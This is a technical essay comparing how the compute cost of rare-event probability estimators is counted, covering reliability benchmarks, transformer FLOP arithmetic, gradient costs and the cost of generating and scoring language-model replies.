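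Their first test problem has four such functions. An older method, AK-MCS, treats them as one combined function and needs 102 evaluations of it, which they list as $102 \times 4 = 408$ calls. Their method needs 40 calls with Kriging and 27 with PC-Kriging. The PC-Kriging version uses about 15 times fewer calls than AK-MCS if the factor of four is included, and about four times fewer if it is not. They point out that their method needs fewer calls either way.

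The second problem is a roof truss with three performance functions. The paper notes that a single finite element run would return all three, but it counts each separately to match earlier papers. If finite element runs were counted instead, the number would be at least the count for the most frequently evaluated function and at most the total for all three.

| Method | Total calls, counted separately | Minimum runs if each returns all three |
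|---|---|---|
| New method with PC-Kriging | 51 | 25 |
| IK-SRA | 114 | 49 |
| AK-SYS | 120 | 54 |
| ALK-TCR | 125 | 56 |

The new method would need at most 51 runs, fewer than the minimum for AK-SYS or ALK-TCR. It would probably also need fewer than IK-SRA, though IK-SRA might need only 49. The stopping rule also affects the count. The Kriging version of the new method first stopped after 43 calls with an error of 1.6% in $\beta$. With a stricter threshold, it needed 59 calls and the error fell to 0.37%.

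The Black-box Reliability Challenge used the other convention, in which every call returned the values for all the individual functions and the whole system. A method that saves compute by evaluating only one function at a time would gain nothing from that in the challenge.

### Formulas in place of simulations

Of the 20 problems in the benchmark of 39 strategies, 18 use formulas that take microseconds to evaluate. The other two use a fairly small finite element model of a transmission tower with 172 bars. The formulas can still test methods meant for expensive simulations, because an estimator that uses only inputs and outputs makes the same calls to a formula as to an hour-long simulation that returns the same values. The number of calls and the error are therefore the same in both cases, and the engineer can account for the time per call afterwards.

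Fast performance functions also make large experiments possible. If each of the 11,700 surrogate analyses had needed 100 one-hour calls, they would have taken over 130 years on one machine. Computing a reliable reference probability, which is needed to check whether an estimate is right, takes even more calls. Moran and Morato used ten sets of $10^8$ samples for each of theirs, which would be impossible with a finite element model that takes an hour per call.

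Unlike a slow simulation, a formula can be studied freely before the official count begins, so an analyst can choose a method that suits it. The Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Introduction* criticises earlier comparisons for allowing such unrealistic exploration and for disclosing only final results. The organisers therefore kept the functions on a server, where entrants submitted inputs and received outputs, with at most 10,000 evaluations per problem. Nine research groups took part. Moustapha and colleagues entered the strategy that their benchmark favoured, and report that it was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. The Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Reliability problems*, published afterwards, lists the first challenge problem as a symbolic function of five variables. Hiding the formulas made the call counts more trustworthy but did not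 show how much computer time the methods needed.

The defence of formulas fails if someone uses a call count to choose a method for a function that really is quick to evaluate. One of Moran and Morato's test functions has a failure probability of $2.22 \times 10^{-3}$. Evaluating the formula on $10^7$ random inputs would estimate this probability with an error of about 0.7%. Their procedure evaluates a Gaussian process on $10^7$ inputs in every round, and each of those evaluations takes more arithmetic than the formula. Naive sampling would therefore take much less computer time, even though it makes 50,000 times as many calls as their procedure, which makes 200.

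## What a forward pass costs in a language model

One can calculate how much compute a language model's forward pass uses, because nearly all the arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications of known size. An engineer who cannot see inside a simulation has to time a call instead. The usual estimate for a language model is two FLOPs per parameter per token, which is accurate for large models with short prompts but can be far off for small models like those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

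### Where the two comes from

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, and passes these vectors through $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both multiply vectors by matrices of weights.

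Multiplying a vector of $a$ numbers by a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns gives $b$ results, each the sum of $a$ products. That takes $ab$ multiplications and almost as many additions, so about $2ab$ FLOPs. The matrix holds $ab$ weights, so this is about two FLOPs per weight. Every token goes through every matrix in the layers, so if the layers hold $N$ weights in total, a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token.

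*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts FLOPs matrix by matrix for models built like GPT-2. In each layer, three matrices turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which takes $6d^2$ FLOPs. A fourth matrix transforms the output of attention, which takes $2d^2$. The feed-forward network expands the vector to $4d$ numbers and shrinks it back, which takes $16d^2$. Each layer therefore takes $24d^2$ FLOPs per token and has $12d^2$ weights, so $L$ layers have $N = 12Ld^2$ weights.

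Attention also involves arithmetic that uses no learned weights. The model multiplies each token's query by the keys of other tokens to get attention weights, then uses these to average the values. If every token attends to all $n$ tokens in the prompt, this takes $4nd$ FLOPs per token in each layer. In GPT-style models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, about half the prompt on average, so the necessary work is about $2nd$. A program that computes all the pairs and then discards the later ones still does the full $4nd$. Either way, the work per token is proportional to $n$, so the total for the prompt grows with $n^2$.

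The last step is the output layer, or unembedding, which turns a token's final vector into logits. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it takes $2dV$ FLOPs at each position where the program applies it. If it does so at $m$ positions, the forward pass takes about

$$C = 24Ld^2n + 2Ldn^2 + 2dVm.$$

The first term is the usual $2N$ per token. The formula leaves out small items such as normalisation and biases. Looking up the prompt's tokens in the input embedding takes almost no arithmetic, although the embedding matrix may hold a large share of the model's parameters.

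### A rule for training large models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularized the shortcut in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, to see how prediction error depends on model size, data and training compute. They needed a simple estimate of compute that would work for all of them.

Their formula for a forward pass has the first two terms above, but they dropped the attention term because it was small for most of their models. The two terms are equal when $n = 12d$, so attention is minor if the prompt is much shorter than twelve times the width. For their usual context of 1,024 tokens, this requires a width well above 85. They listed the output layer's FLOPs separately but left them out of the total. They also excluded the embedding parameters from $N$ because this gave cleaner scaling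 laws.

Both omissions can matter in other settings. If a program computes logits at every position, the output layer takes $V/(12Ld)$ times as many FLOPs as the matrices in the layers. This ratio is about 5% for a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2, and a vocabulary of 50,257. It is 393% for a model with two layers of width 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262.

Later papers count these terms differently. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) included embeddings and the output layer. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the output term to the formula and warns that ignoring embedding parameters and their FLOPs can bias estimates for small models. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the input and output vocabulary matrices hold 15% to 67% of all parameters, depending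 on the model, so the paper distinguishes three parameter counts: the layers alone, the layers plus the output matrix, and all parameters.

For the two-layer model, these counts are about 6.3 million, 31 million and 56 million. Applying "two FLOPs per parameter" to the last count gives 3.3 billion FLOPs for a 30-token prompt, which is about eight times the true amount if the program computes logits only at the last position.

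In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so $N$ should include only those weights.

### One operation or two

The two in $2N$ comes from counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as separate operations, as Kaplan and colleagues do. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, the documentation for the flopscope tool, counts the pair as one operation because processors can carry out both in a single instruction, though it acknowledges that two is the common textbook convention. Multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix therefore counts as $mkn$ operations in flopscope and $2mkn$ in most papers on language models.

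If both methods in a comparison consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two cuts both totals in half and doesn't change the ranking. But an addition outside a matrix product counts as one operation under either convention. A method that mostly performs separate additions, comparisons or sorting therefore gets little or no reduction, so it could rank below a matrix-heavy method whose total was previously larger by less than a factor of two. The larger danger is taking one method's FLOPs from a paper that counts a multiply-add as two operations and the other's from a tool that counts it as one.

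Flopscope also gives some operations a higher weight. An exponential counts as 16 operations, for example, because a processor computes it in many small steps. This hardly affects the total for a forward pass. With a 30-token prompt, the two-layer model applies its nonlinear function to about 123,000 numbers in the feed-forward networks. At 16 operations each, that adds around 1% to the layers' operation count. The weights could matter more for an estimator that does much of its computation outside the model.

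### The two-layer model in numbers

Wu and Hilton's models have one, two or four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262. The sizes of the published weight files are consistent with the standard transformer shape. Two standard layers together hold 6.3 million weights, and separate input and output matrices hold 24.7 million each. At four bytes per weight, these 55.7 million weights would take up 223 megabytes. Nanda's two-layer file, *GELU_2L512W_C4_Code*, is 227 megabytes, and the four-layer file, *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, is 254 megabytes. The difference of 27 megabytes is close to the 25 that two more standard layers would add, and biases and other small items could explain the rest.

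The prompts in the benchmark have between 21 and 34 tokens. For a prompt of 30, the parts of the formula are:

- **Matrices in the layers:** $24 \times 2 \times 512^2 \times 30 \approx 3.8 \times 10^8$ FLOPs.
- **Attention between tokens:** $2 \times 2 \times 512 \times 30^2 \approx 1.8 \times 10^6$ FLOPs.
- **Output layer at one position:** $2 \times 512 \times 48{,}262 \approx 4.9 \times 10^7$ FLOPs.
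- **Output layer at all 30 positions:** about $1.5 \times 10^9$ FLOPs.

Attention between tokens adds only half a percent to the layers' compute, so whether the program computes the unnecessary pairs hardly matters here. The output layer matters much more. The task is to predict the token after the prompt, which requires logits only at the last position. However, the benchmark models come from TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models. Its source code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, applies the output matrix to every position unless the user asks for no logits at all.

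| What the program computes | Multiply-add counted as one | Multiply-add counted as two |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only | $1.9 \times 10^8$ | $3.8 \times 10^8$ |
| Layers, and logits at the last position | $2.1 \times 10^8$ | $4.3 \times 10^8$ |
| Layers, and logits at every position | $9.3 \times 10^8$ | $1.9 \times 10^9$ |

Computing logits at every position multiplies the FLOPs in a call by 4.3 without changing the probability estimate. Counting each multiply-add as two operations instead of one doubles the figure again, so the highest figure for a full call is nearly nine times the lowest. The unnecessary logits are extra arithmetic that the program performs, while the multiply-add convention only changes how operations are counted. A comparison could count either the work the program did or the work the method requires, but it should do the same for every method.

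A call could take even fewer than $4.3 \times 10^8$ FLOPs. The second layer has to compute keys and values for all the tokens, but the remaining steps only for the last one. Skipping those steps for the other 29 tokens would save about $1.5 \times 10^8$ FLOPs and bring the call down to $2.8 \times 10^8$. The TransformerLens code runs each layer in full on every position, so a user would have to write this shortcut separately.

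Readers can sometimes infer the counting rule from a published total. Parulekar and Liu give $2.30 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per target for the forward passes of ITGIS, the importance sampler that uses gradients, which is $3.5 \times 10^8$ per call over 65,536 samples. Computing logits at every position would take more than that even for a 21-token prompt, at $1.3 \times 10^9$ if a multiply-add counts as two or $6.5 \times 10^8$ if it counts as one. Computing logits only at the last position and counting a multiply-add as one gives too little, just $2.4 \times 10^8$ for a 34-token prompt. The published figure therefore fits only if a multiply-add counts as two and logits are counted at the last position or not at all. If their program used the library's default, it did several times more arithmetic than the figure suggests.

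### Calls of different sizes

A call count does not reflect prompt length. With logits at the last position, the two-layer model needs $3.1 \times 10^8$ FLOPs for a 21-token prompt and $4.8 \times 10^8$ for a 34-token prompt, about 1.5 times as many. This difference does not matter if all the estimators use the same prompts. It would matter if one of them could use longer prompts, or if someone averaged call counts over tasks with different prompt lengths.

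The gap is much larger for realistic prompts. A 1,000-token prompt would take about $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs on a model of this shape, 34 times as many as a 30-token prompt. Most of the increase comes from having more tokens, but attention also grows from half a percent of the layer matrices' FLOPs to 16%. At 6,144 tokens, twelve times the model's width, attention would take as many FLOPs as the layer matrices.

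A forward pass also takes more compute in a larger model, and how much more depends on where logits are computed. Going from one layer to four multiplies the compute for a 30-token call by 3.4 with logits at the last position, but by only 1.3 with logits at every position, because the output layer then accounts for most of the compute in all three models.

### Calls that run only part of the model

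Some estimators don't need to run the whole model on every call. Wu and Hilton's QLD, for example, works with the activations just before the output matrix. A program can collect these without computing logits, which the TransformerLens documentation recommends as faster when only the activations matter. The pass then takes $3.8 \times 10^8$ FLOPs, 88% of a call with logits at the last position and 20% of one with logits at every position.

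The same library can also resume a forward pass from stored activations at a later layer. Running only the second layer and computing the last-position logits takes about $2.4 \times 10^8$ FLOPs, or 56% of a full call.

Parulekar and Liu's splitting method runs none of the model's layers. It moves a population of 2,000 activation vectors and, for each proposed move, checks how close the target token is to having the highest logit. Each check multiplies the proposed vector by a $512 \times 512$ matrix to convert it from rescaled coordinates back to the model's own, then normalises it and multiplies it by the output matrix. The program must compute all 48,262 logits, because any other token might have the highest one. The gradient that guides the moves comes from a simple distribution fitted to the activations, not from the language model.

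One such check takes about $5.0 \times 10^7$ FLOPs, nearly all of them in the output layer. The table compares it with a full call on a 30-token prompt. The last row describes an invented model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Model | Full call, logits at last position | Partial call | Partial calls for the price of one full call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | $2.4 \times 10^8$ | $5.0 \times 10^7$ | 4.8 |
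| 2 layers | $4.3 \times 10^8$ | $5.0 \times 10^7$ | 8.6 |
| 4 layers | $8.1 \times 10^8$ | $5.0 \times 10^7$ | 16 |
| 32 layers, wider | $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ | $4.4 \times 10^8$ | 870 |

A check should therefore be counted as a fraction of a full call. On the two-layer model, the 1.8 million checks in one level take as much arithmetic as 210,000 full calls that compute logits only at the last position, which is over three times the benchmark's budget of 65,536 calls. If full calls compute logits at every position, the level is equivalent to 48,000 calls, which is within the budget. A complete run has many levels and exceeds the budget either way.

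On the larger model, one level would take only about as much arithmetic as 2,000 full calls, and 30 levels would take slightly less than 65,536 full calls. This assumes that the method needs the same number of moves in a space with eight times as many dimensions, which may be optimistic. Parulekar and Liu tested the method only on models with one to four layers.

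## What a gradient costs

Some estimators need the gradient of the performance function as well as its value. Finite differences rerun the function once for every input variable. An adjoint solve adds roughly one more simulation, however many variables there are. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train neural networks, multiplies the function's operation count by a small constant. The same estimator can therefore be efficient with one method and impractical with another, even if it draws the same samples.

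### Finite differences

With a small step $h$, the finite-difference estimate of each partial derivative of $g$ at a point $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With $d$ variables, the value and gradient together take $d + 1$ calls. A more accurate version steps in both directions and takes $2d + 1$. The calls don't depend on each other, so an engineer with enough machines can run them all at once.

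The step size for finite differences is hard to choose because shrinking it reduces the approximation error but increases the rounding error, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains. If the simulation uses an iterative solver, the difference between two runs may be mostly solver error. But according to *Computing Derivatives*, finite differences are the only viable option when the analyst can see only inputs and outputs.

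### Adjoint solves

An adjoint solve uses the equations inside the simulation. A linear finite element model solves $Ku = f$ for the displacements $u$, where the stiffness matrix $K$ and the loads $f$ depend on the random inputs $x$. Suppose failure means that a displacement $c^\top u$ reaches a limit $b$, so $g = b - c^\top u$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = -\lambda^\top\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_i}u\right), \qquad K^\top \lambda = c.$$

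The vector $\lambda$ is the same for every variable, so the program solves for it only once, and each further variable takes only some multiplications. If the solver has kept its factorisation of $K$ from the first solve, solving for $\lambda$ takes much less work than that first solve did.

When the simulation runs forward in time, the adjoint is a second, linear equation that runs backward from the end. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) says the gradient takes at most twice the compute of the forward simulation. He also quotes Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called the factor of $n + 1$ a "common misconception" and said the ratio is usually 1.5. However, Griewank describes writing the adjoint code as a substantial and recurring effort for models of the atmosphere and oceans.

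### Reverse-mode differentiation

Reverse-mode differentiation applies the same idea to any program made of simple differentiable operations. Take $y = (x_1 x_2 + x_3)^2$. The program computes $y$ in three operations, first $a = x_1 x_2$, then $b = a + x_3$, then $y = b^2$. Reverse mode then works backward from $y$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $2b$, and because $b$ is the sum of $a$ and $x_3$, $2b$ is also the derivative with respect to each of them. Multiplying $2b$ by $x_2$ gives the derivative with respect to $x_1$, and multiplying it by $x_1$ gives the derivative with respect to $x_2$. The backward sweep takes three multiplications, so the value and the gradient together take six operations. Finite differences would take four evaluations of $y$, or twelve operations, not counting the subtractions and divisions.

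Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that the ratio stays bounded however many variables there are. Suppose a program computes a rational function with $A$ additions and subtractions, $S$ multiplications by constants, and $M$ other multiplications and divisions. Then another program computes the function and all its partial derivatives with at most

$$2A + 2S + 4M$$

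operations, which is never more than four times the original number. If only multiplications and divisions count, the factor is 3. Other texts give other constants because they count different operations or cover more functions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem for polynomials with a factor of 5. For general programs, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) cites Griewank and Walther's bound of 6, with typical values of 2 to 3.

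The bound holds only if the program consists of elementary operations whose derivatives each take at most a fixed multiple of the operation's own compute. The bound applies to operation counts, and Griewank warns that the ratio of run times may be significantly larger because of overheads such as retrieving stored intermediate values.

The function must also have a single output. With $m$ outputs the bound is $m$ times larger, and Griewank gives a simple function for which no method can avoid this growth. A language model's forward pass produces the logits of every token at once, but one backward pass gives the gradient of only one target's logit. Gradients for 256 targets on the same prompt would take 256 backward passes. For Wu and Hilton's models, 512 backward passes would be enough for all 48,262 tokens, because every logit is a weighted sum of the same 512 final activations. Even so,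 an estimator that uses gradients usually needs much more compute per target than one that only runs the model forward.

### Full gradients and input gradients in a transformer

In a transformer's forward pass, a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $z = Wx$. The backward pass starts from the gradient with respect to $z$ and can compute two things, for which *OptPipe* (2025) gives the formulas:

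$$\nabla_x = W^\top \nabla_z, \qquad \nabla_W = \nabla_z\, x^\top.$$

At each layer, a full backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input, which the program passes back to the previous layer, and another for the weights. Each takes one multiplication per weight, the same as the forward step, so a full backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the same ratio. An input gradient doesn't require the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass. Including the forward pass, the total is about three forward passes for a full gradient and two for an input gradient.

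Baur and Strassen's formula gives the same two ratios. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition. These two operations become $2 + 2 = 4$ if the weights are constants, which is twice the original count, and $2 + 4 = 6$ if the weights are variables too, which is three times the original count.

LoRA trains small matrices added to a model and leaves the original weights fixed, so it skips nearly all the weight gradients. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that Schulman and colleagues (2025) matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute, which fits the counts above: two units instead of three.

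The input gradient takes more FLOPs than one forward pass because attention multiplies activations by other activations. Both factors depend on the prompt, so the backward pass needs two multiplications for each forward one even if the weights are fixed. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) finds that the input part of a transformer layer's backward pass takes more FLOPs than the forward pass and the weight part takes fewer, while the two parts add up to exactly two forward passes. For a model of width 512, the input part takes about 1% more than the forward pass through the layers with a 30-token prompt, 14% more with 1,000 tokens, and 50% more with 6,144.

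At the output layer, by contrast, the gradient can take less compute than the forward step. The gradient of a single logit with respect to the final activations is one column of the output matrix, which the program can look up. A general-purpose program may instead multiply the whole matrix by a vector of zeros with a single 1 in it, which takes as many FLOPs as the forward step. In PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, weights require gradients by default, so an ordinary backward pass for an input gradient may also compute weight gradients that the user doesn't need. The total is then equivalent to 3 forward passes instead of 2.

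### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

An estimator that searches for prompts has to identify which tokens would raise the target's logit. Trying every replacement at every position of a 30-token prompt would take about 1.4 million forward passes. The input gradient gives a linear estimate of the effect of every replacement from one backward pass, but that pass ends at the embeddings, the 512-number vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Scoring every possible token then requires multiplying the gradient at each position by the embedding matrix, which has 48,262 rows of 512 numbers.

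That takes 49 million FLOPs per position, the same as computing the logits, and about $1.5 \times 10^9$ for 30 positions. The scores therefore take 3.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

ITGIS, the importance sampler that treats token positions independently, needs only the average score over a batch of 256 prompts. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear, so with $G_b$ for the embedding gradients of prompt $b$ and $E$ for the embedding matrix,

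$$\frac{1}{256}\sum_{b=1}^{256} G_b E^\top = \left(\frac{1}{256}\sum_{b=1}^{256} G_b\right) E^\top.$$

The left side takes 256 large multiplications, while the right side takes only one. Averaging first reduces the scoring work to about 6 million FLOPs per prompt, just over 1% of a forward pass. The table gives totals for the two-layer model with a 30-token prompt. A multiply-add counts as two operations, and logits are computed only at the last position.

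| Work per prompt | FLOPs | In forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $4.3 \times 10^8$ | 1 |
| Forward pass and input gradient | $8.1 \times 10^8$ | 1.9 |
| The same, with scores for each prompt | $2.3 \times 10^9$ | 5.3 |
| The same, with scores for the batch average | $8.2 \times 10^8$ | 1.9 |

The last two rows describe the same estimator with the same samples, and their scores are identical in exact arithmetic. Counting the compute for ITGIS therefore requires checking which version the code runs.

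Averaging doesn't help a method that needs separate scores for each prompt. In MHIS, Wu and Hilton's other importance sampler, each random walk uses its own gradient to choose its next move. But each step replaces only one token, so it needs scores at only one position. Each set of scores takes about 12% of a forward pass, and a step may need two sets because the acceptance rule also requires the probability of the reverse move.

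### Memory

A program that only runs forward can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Reverse mode needs many of them again for the backward pass. In the worst case, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, the storage required for this grows in proportion to the number of operations in the function.

The program can recompute these values instead of storing them, which saves memory but adds FLOPs. For a transformer, *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) counts a full gradient at 8 FLOPs per parameter and token with recomputed activations, and 6 without. That is equivalent to 4 forward passes instead of 3. By the same reasoning, an input gradient would take 3 forward passes instead of 2.

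Wu and Hilton's models are small enough that recomputation is probably unnecessary, but the token scores can still take a lot of memory. A full set for one 30-token prompt has 1.4 million entries, or 5.8 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 256 prompts would need 1.5 gigabytes, while scores averaged over the batch need only 5.8 megabytes.

### Hamiltonian samplers recounted

*Hamiltonian MCMC Methods for Estimating Rare Events Probabilities in High-Dimensional Problems* (Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht, 2020) compares subset simulation with two samplers that use gradients. The first, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the current point a random momentum, follows its path through a series of small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. This lets it travel much further than an ordinary random walk, but every step needs a new gradient. The second, a quasi-Newton version, also estimates the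 curvature of the target distribution from the gradients it has already computed.

The target distribution is the original one multiplied by a smooth function that is larger where $g$ is lower, so the samples gather near and inside the failure region. Reweighting them afterwards gives the failure probability without further calls. For standard normal inputs $\theta$, the gradient that moves the sampler has the form

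$$-\theta - w\,\nabla g(\theta),$$

where $w$ is a positive number that depends only on the value of $g$. The first term pulls the point towards likely inputs and takes almost no computation. The second pushes it towards failure and requires the gradient of the performance function.

Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht supply exact gradients for all their test functions and count a value and its gradient as one call. They ran each method 500 times on a two-dimensional problem with a failure probability of $4.73 \times 10^{-6}$. Subset simulation took between 5,453 and 5,552 calls, depending on the variant. The table uses the variant with the fewest calls, which also had the smallest error. It also includes a recount at three calls per gradient, the number finite differences need in two dimensions.

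| Method | Calls, gradient free | Relative error of a run | Calls with finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 5,453 | 94% | 5,453 |
| Hamiltonian | 1,638 | 12% | 4,914 |
| Quasi-Newton Hamiltonian | 573 | 18% | 1,719 |

Both gradient methods still use fewer calls than subset simulation. The Hamiltonian sampler keeps this advantage until a value and gradient together count as about 3.3 calls, and the quasi-Newton version keeps it until about 9.5. Two-sided differences take five calls, so with them the Hamiltonian sampler would need more calls than subset simulation.

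These thresholds ignore accuracy, and the gradient methods were far more accurate. Multiplying the squared relative error by the number of calls gives about 4,820 for subset simulation, 24 for the Hamiltonian sampler and 19 for the quasi-Newton version. By this measure, the two gradient methods break even with subset simulation when a gradient takes as much compute as about 200 and 260 calls, respectively, so both would easily keep their advantage with finite differences in two dimensions.

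In a hundred dimensions, finite differences take 101 calls per gradient. The paper has four groups of problems with 100 or 102 variables, 15 cases in all. For some of these, the table gives the break-even number of calls per gradient, again using squared error times calls and the best variant of subset simulation.

| Problem | Failure probability | Subset simulation: calls, error | Quasi-Newton: calls, error | Break-even price |
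|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4,610, 30% | 5,617, 33% | 0.7 |
| Linear | $1.28 \times 10^{-12}$ | 11,449, 86% | 8,639, 29% | 12 |
| Strongly curved | $1.15 \times 10^{-6}$ | 12,109, 143% | 8,651, 22% | 59 |
| 34-storey building | $3.47 \times 10^{-4}$ | 7,400, 19% | 6,114, 21% | 1.0 |
| 34-storey building | $2.56 \times 10^{-7}$ | 12,815, 35% | 8,117, 15% | 8.6 |

The highest break-even value for a gradient in any of the 15 cases is 59, so subset simulation wins all of them when gradients are computed by finite differences. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht acknowledge that their methods would not be competitive if gradients were computed numerically, which is right for these problems but too pessimistic for the two-dimensional one.

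An adjoint solver restores most of the quasi-Newton sampler's advantage. If each gradient counts as two limit-state calls, the sampler does better in 11 of the 15 cases, practically ties in two, and does worse in the other two, where the failure probability is relatively high. Its advantage generally grows as failure becomes rarer. The exact count is only a rough guide, because Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht did not optimise the settings for each problem.

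The usual defence of test functions that take little compute is weaker for estimators that use gradients. A formula's gradient is easy to derive by hand, but many engineering simulations don't provide one. An engineer should therefore check which gradients the solver provides before relying on the published call counts.

### Gradients of a fitted density

Some methods use gradients but never differentiate the model. *Hamiltonian Flow Simulation of Rare Events* (Douady and Miryusupov, 2017) moves samples with the gradient of a log probability density. It uses the rare event only to reject proposed points that fall outside it, in which case the sample stays where it is. This corresponds to keeping only the first term in the formula for the other Hamiltonian samplers.

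Parulekar and Liu's splitting method for language models also takes its gradient from a distribution fitted to stored activations. If that distribution is a Gaussian, rescaled to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, the gradient at a point $u$ is $-u$. Computing it takes 512 sign changes, compared with about 380 million FLOPs for an input gradient through the two-layer model. Counting a backward pass for every gradient would greatly overstate this method's compute.

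However, the gradient that takes less compute is less informative. It points towards typical activations rather than those that produce the target token, so the method relies on its many proposed moves to find the event.

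## Generated text, caching, batching and elapsed time

The language model estimators described so far check a single output token. When the event is a property of a whole reply, such as whether a story turns toxic, the model has to generate the reply before the estimator can check for the event. The compute for one sample then depends on the length of the reply and on how much earlier computation the program can reuse. The elapsed time also depends on how many replies the program generates at once.

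### Generating a text and scoring one

A language model generates text by running a forward pass, drawing the next token from the resulting probabilities, appending it and repeating. If a program reprocessed the whole text for each new token, a 100-token prompt and a 100-token reply would require processing 14,950 token positions. A new token's attention step uses the keys and values of the earlier tokens, but in GPT-style models these do not change as the text grows, so programs store them in a key-value cache. After the prompt, they process only the newest token at each step, which reduces the total to 199 positions, 75 times fewer.

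Scoring means computing the probability that a model would have produced a text that already exists. Importance sampling needs this probability for its weights. For a reply $x$ with $T$ tokens it is a product of one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Because every token is already known, one forward pass over the whole text gives all the factors of its probability. This takes as many FLOPs as generating the text with a cache, but it can be much faster, because the chip reads the model's weights from memory on every pass and generation needs a separate pass for each token.

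Suppose a model with 8 billion two-byte weights runs on a hypothetical chip that performs $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second and reads $4 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second. Reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. Generating the 100-token reply takes 100 passes, or 0.4 seconds, nearly all of it for reading weights. Scoring the same reply takes one pass of about 4 milliseconds, because the 3.2 milliseconds of arithmetic for 199 positions can run during the reading. Scoring is therefore about 100 times faster, although both use the same number of FLOPs.

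This advantage disappears if the program generates many replies in parallel. With 250 replies in a batch, the program reads the weights once for every 250 new tokens, and the arithmetic for those tokens also takes 4 milliseconds. All 250 replies finish in about 0.4 seconds, the same time as one reply alone. Scoring 250 replies to a shared prompt also takes about 0.4 seconds, because the arithmetic now limits the speed.

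### What a sample count leaves out

Suppose a model usually answers a certain request with a 40-token refusal, while replies that contain the rare event are 400 tokens long. Naive sampling of 10,000 replies generates about 400,000 tokens. An importance sampler that needs only 1,000 replies, nearly all of them long, generates about the same number. It also has to score those replies, so it does about twice as much arithmetic as naive sampling even though it draws a tenth as many samples.

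The prompt can also distort the count. With a 1,000-token prompt and 100-token replies, 1,000 samples take 1.1 million token positions if the program processes the prompt each time. If it processes the prompt once and shares the cache, they take about 101,000, roughly one-eleventh as many. Samples can share the cache this way only if they have the same prompt. Wu and Hilton's estimators draw a new prompt for every sample, so they cannot save this compute.

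### Importance sampling from an altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. The paper samples replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, and a judge model classifies each reply as harmful or not.

They tested five models on 313 queries, with 10,000 naive samples per query as the reference, and report that importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reference is rough, because 10,000 samples give only about ten hits for a probability of $10^{-3}$ and about one for $10^{-4}$. The comparison also leaves out queries for which none of the reference samples were harmful, which are probably the rarest cases. The factor of 10 to 20 is therefore a ratio of sample counts at which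 the two estimates roughly agree, not a measured ratio of variances.

The paper reports no FLOPs or running times, but its design shows what else must be computed. The altered model generates each reply, and the original model has to score it for the importance weight. To keep the two distributions close, the sampler can mix the models' probabilities at every token, which requires running both models at every step. Alternatively, it can take the first $t$ tokens from the altered model and the rest from the original. The altered model then processes only those $t$ tokens, while the original processes the whole reply.

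Choosing the altered model's settings also takes compute. Angell and colleagues do this once per target model, on 10% of the queries. They generate replies under randomly chosen settings, judge them, and score the same replies under each candidate setting to see which would give the lowest variance. Each candidate therefore requires one forward pass per reply but no newly generated text.

Judging the replies can also take substantial compute. A fine-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters judges harmful replies. GPT-OSS-120B judges flattery and invented facts, and it processes each reply twice, although the models under test have only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

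The table gives the compute per query, where one unit is the compute for generating a reply with the original model and all replies are assumed to have the same length. An importance sample then takes two units before judging. We also assume that the search generates 1,000 replies for each query it uses and scores each reply under ten settings, and that judging a reply takes one unit. These last three figures are invented.

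| What is counted | Naive sampling | Importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies used in the estimate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Running both models | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Both models and the search | 10,000 | 3,200 | 3.1 |
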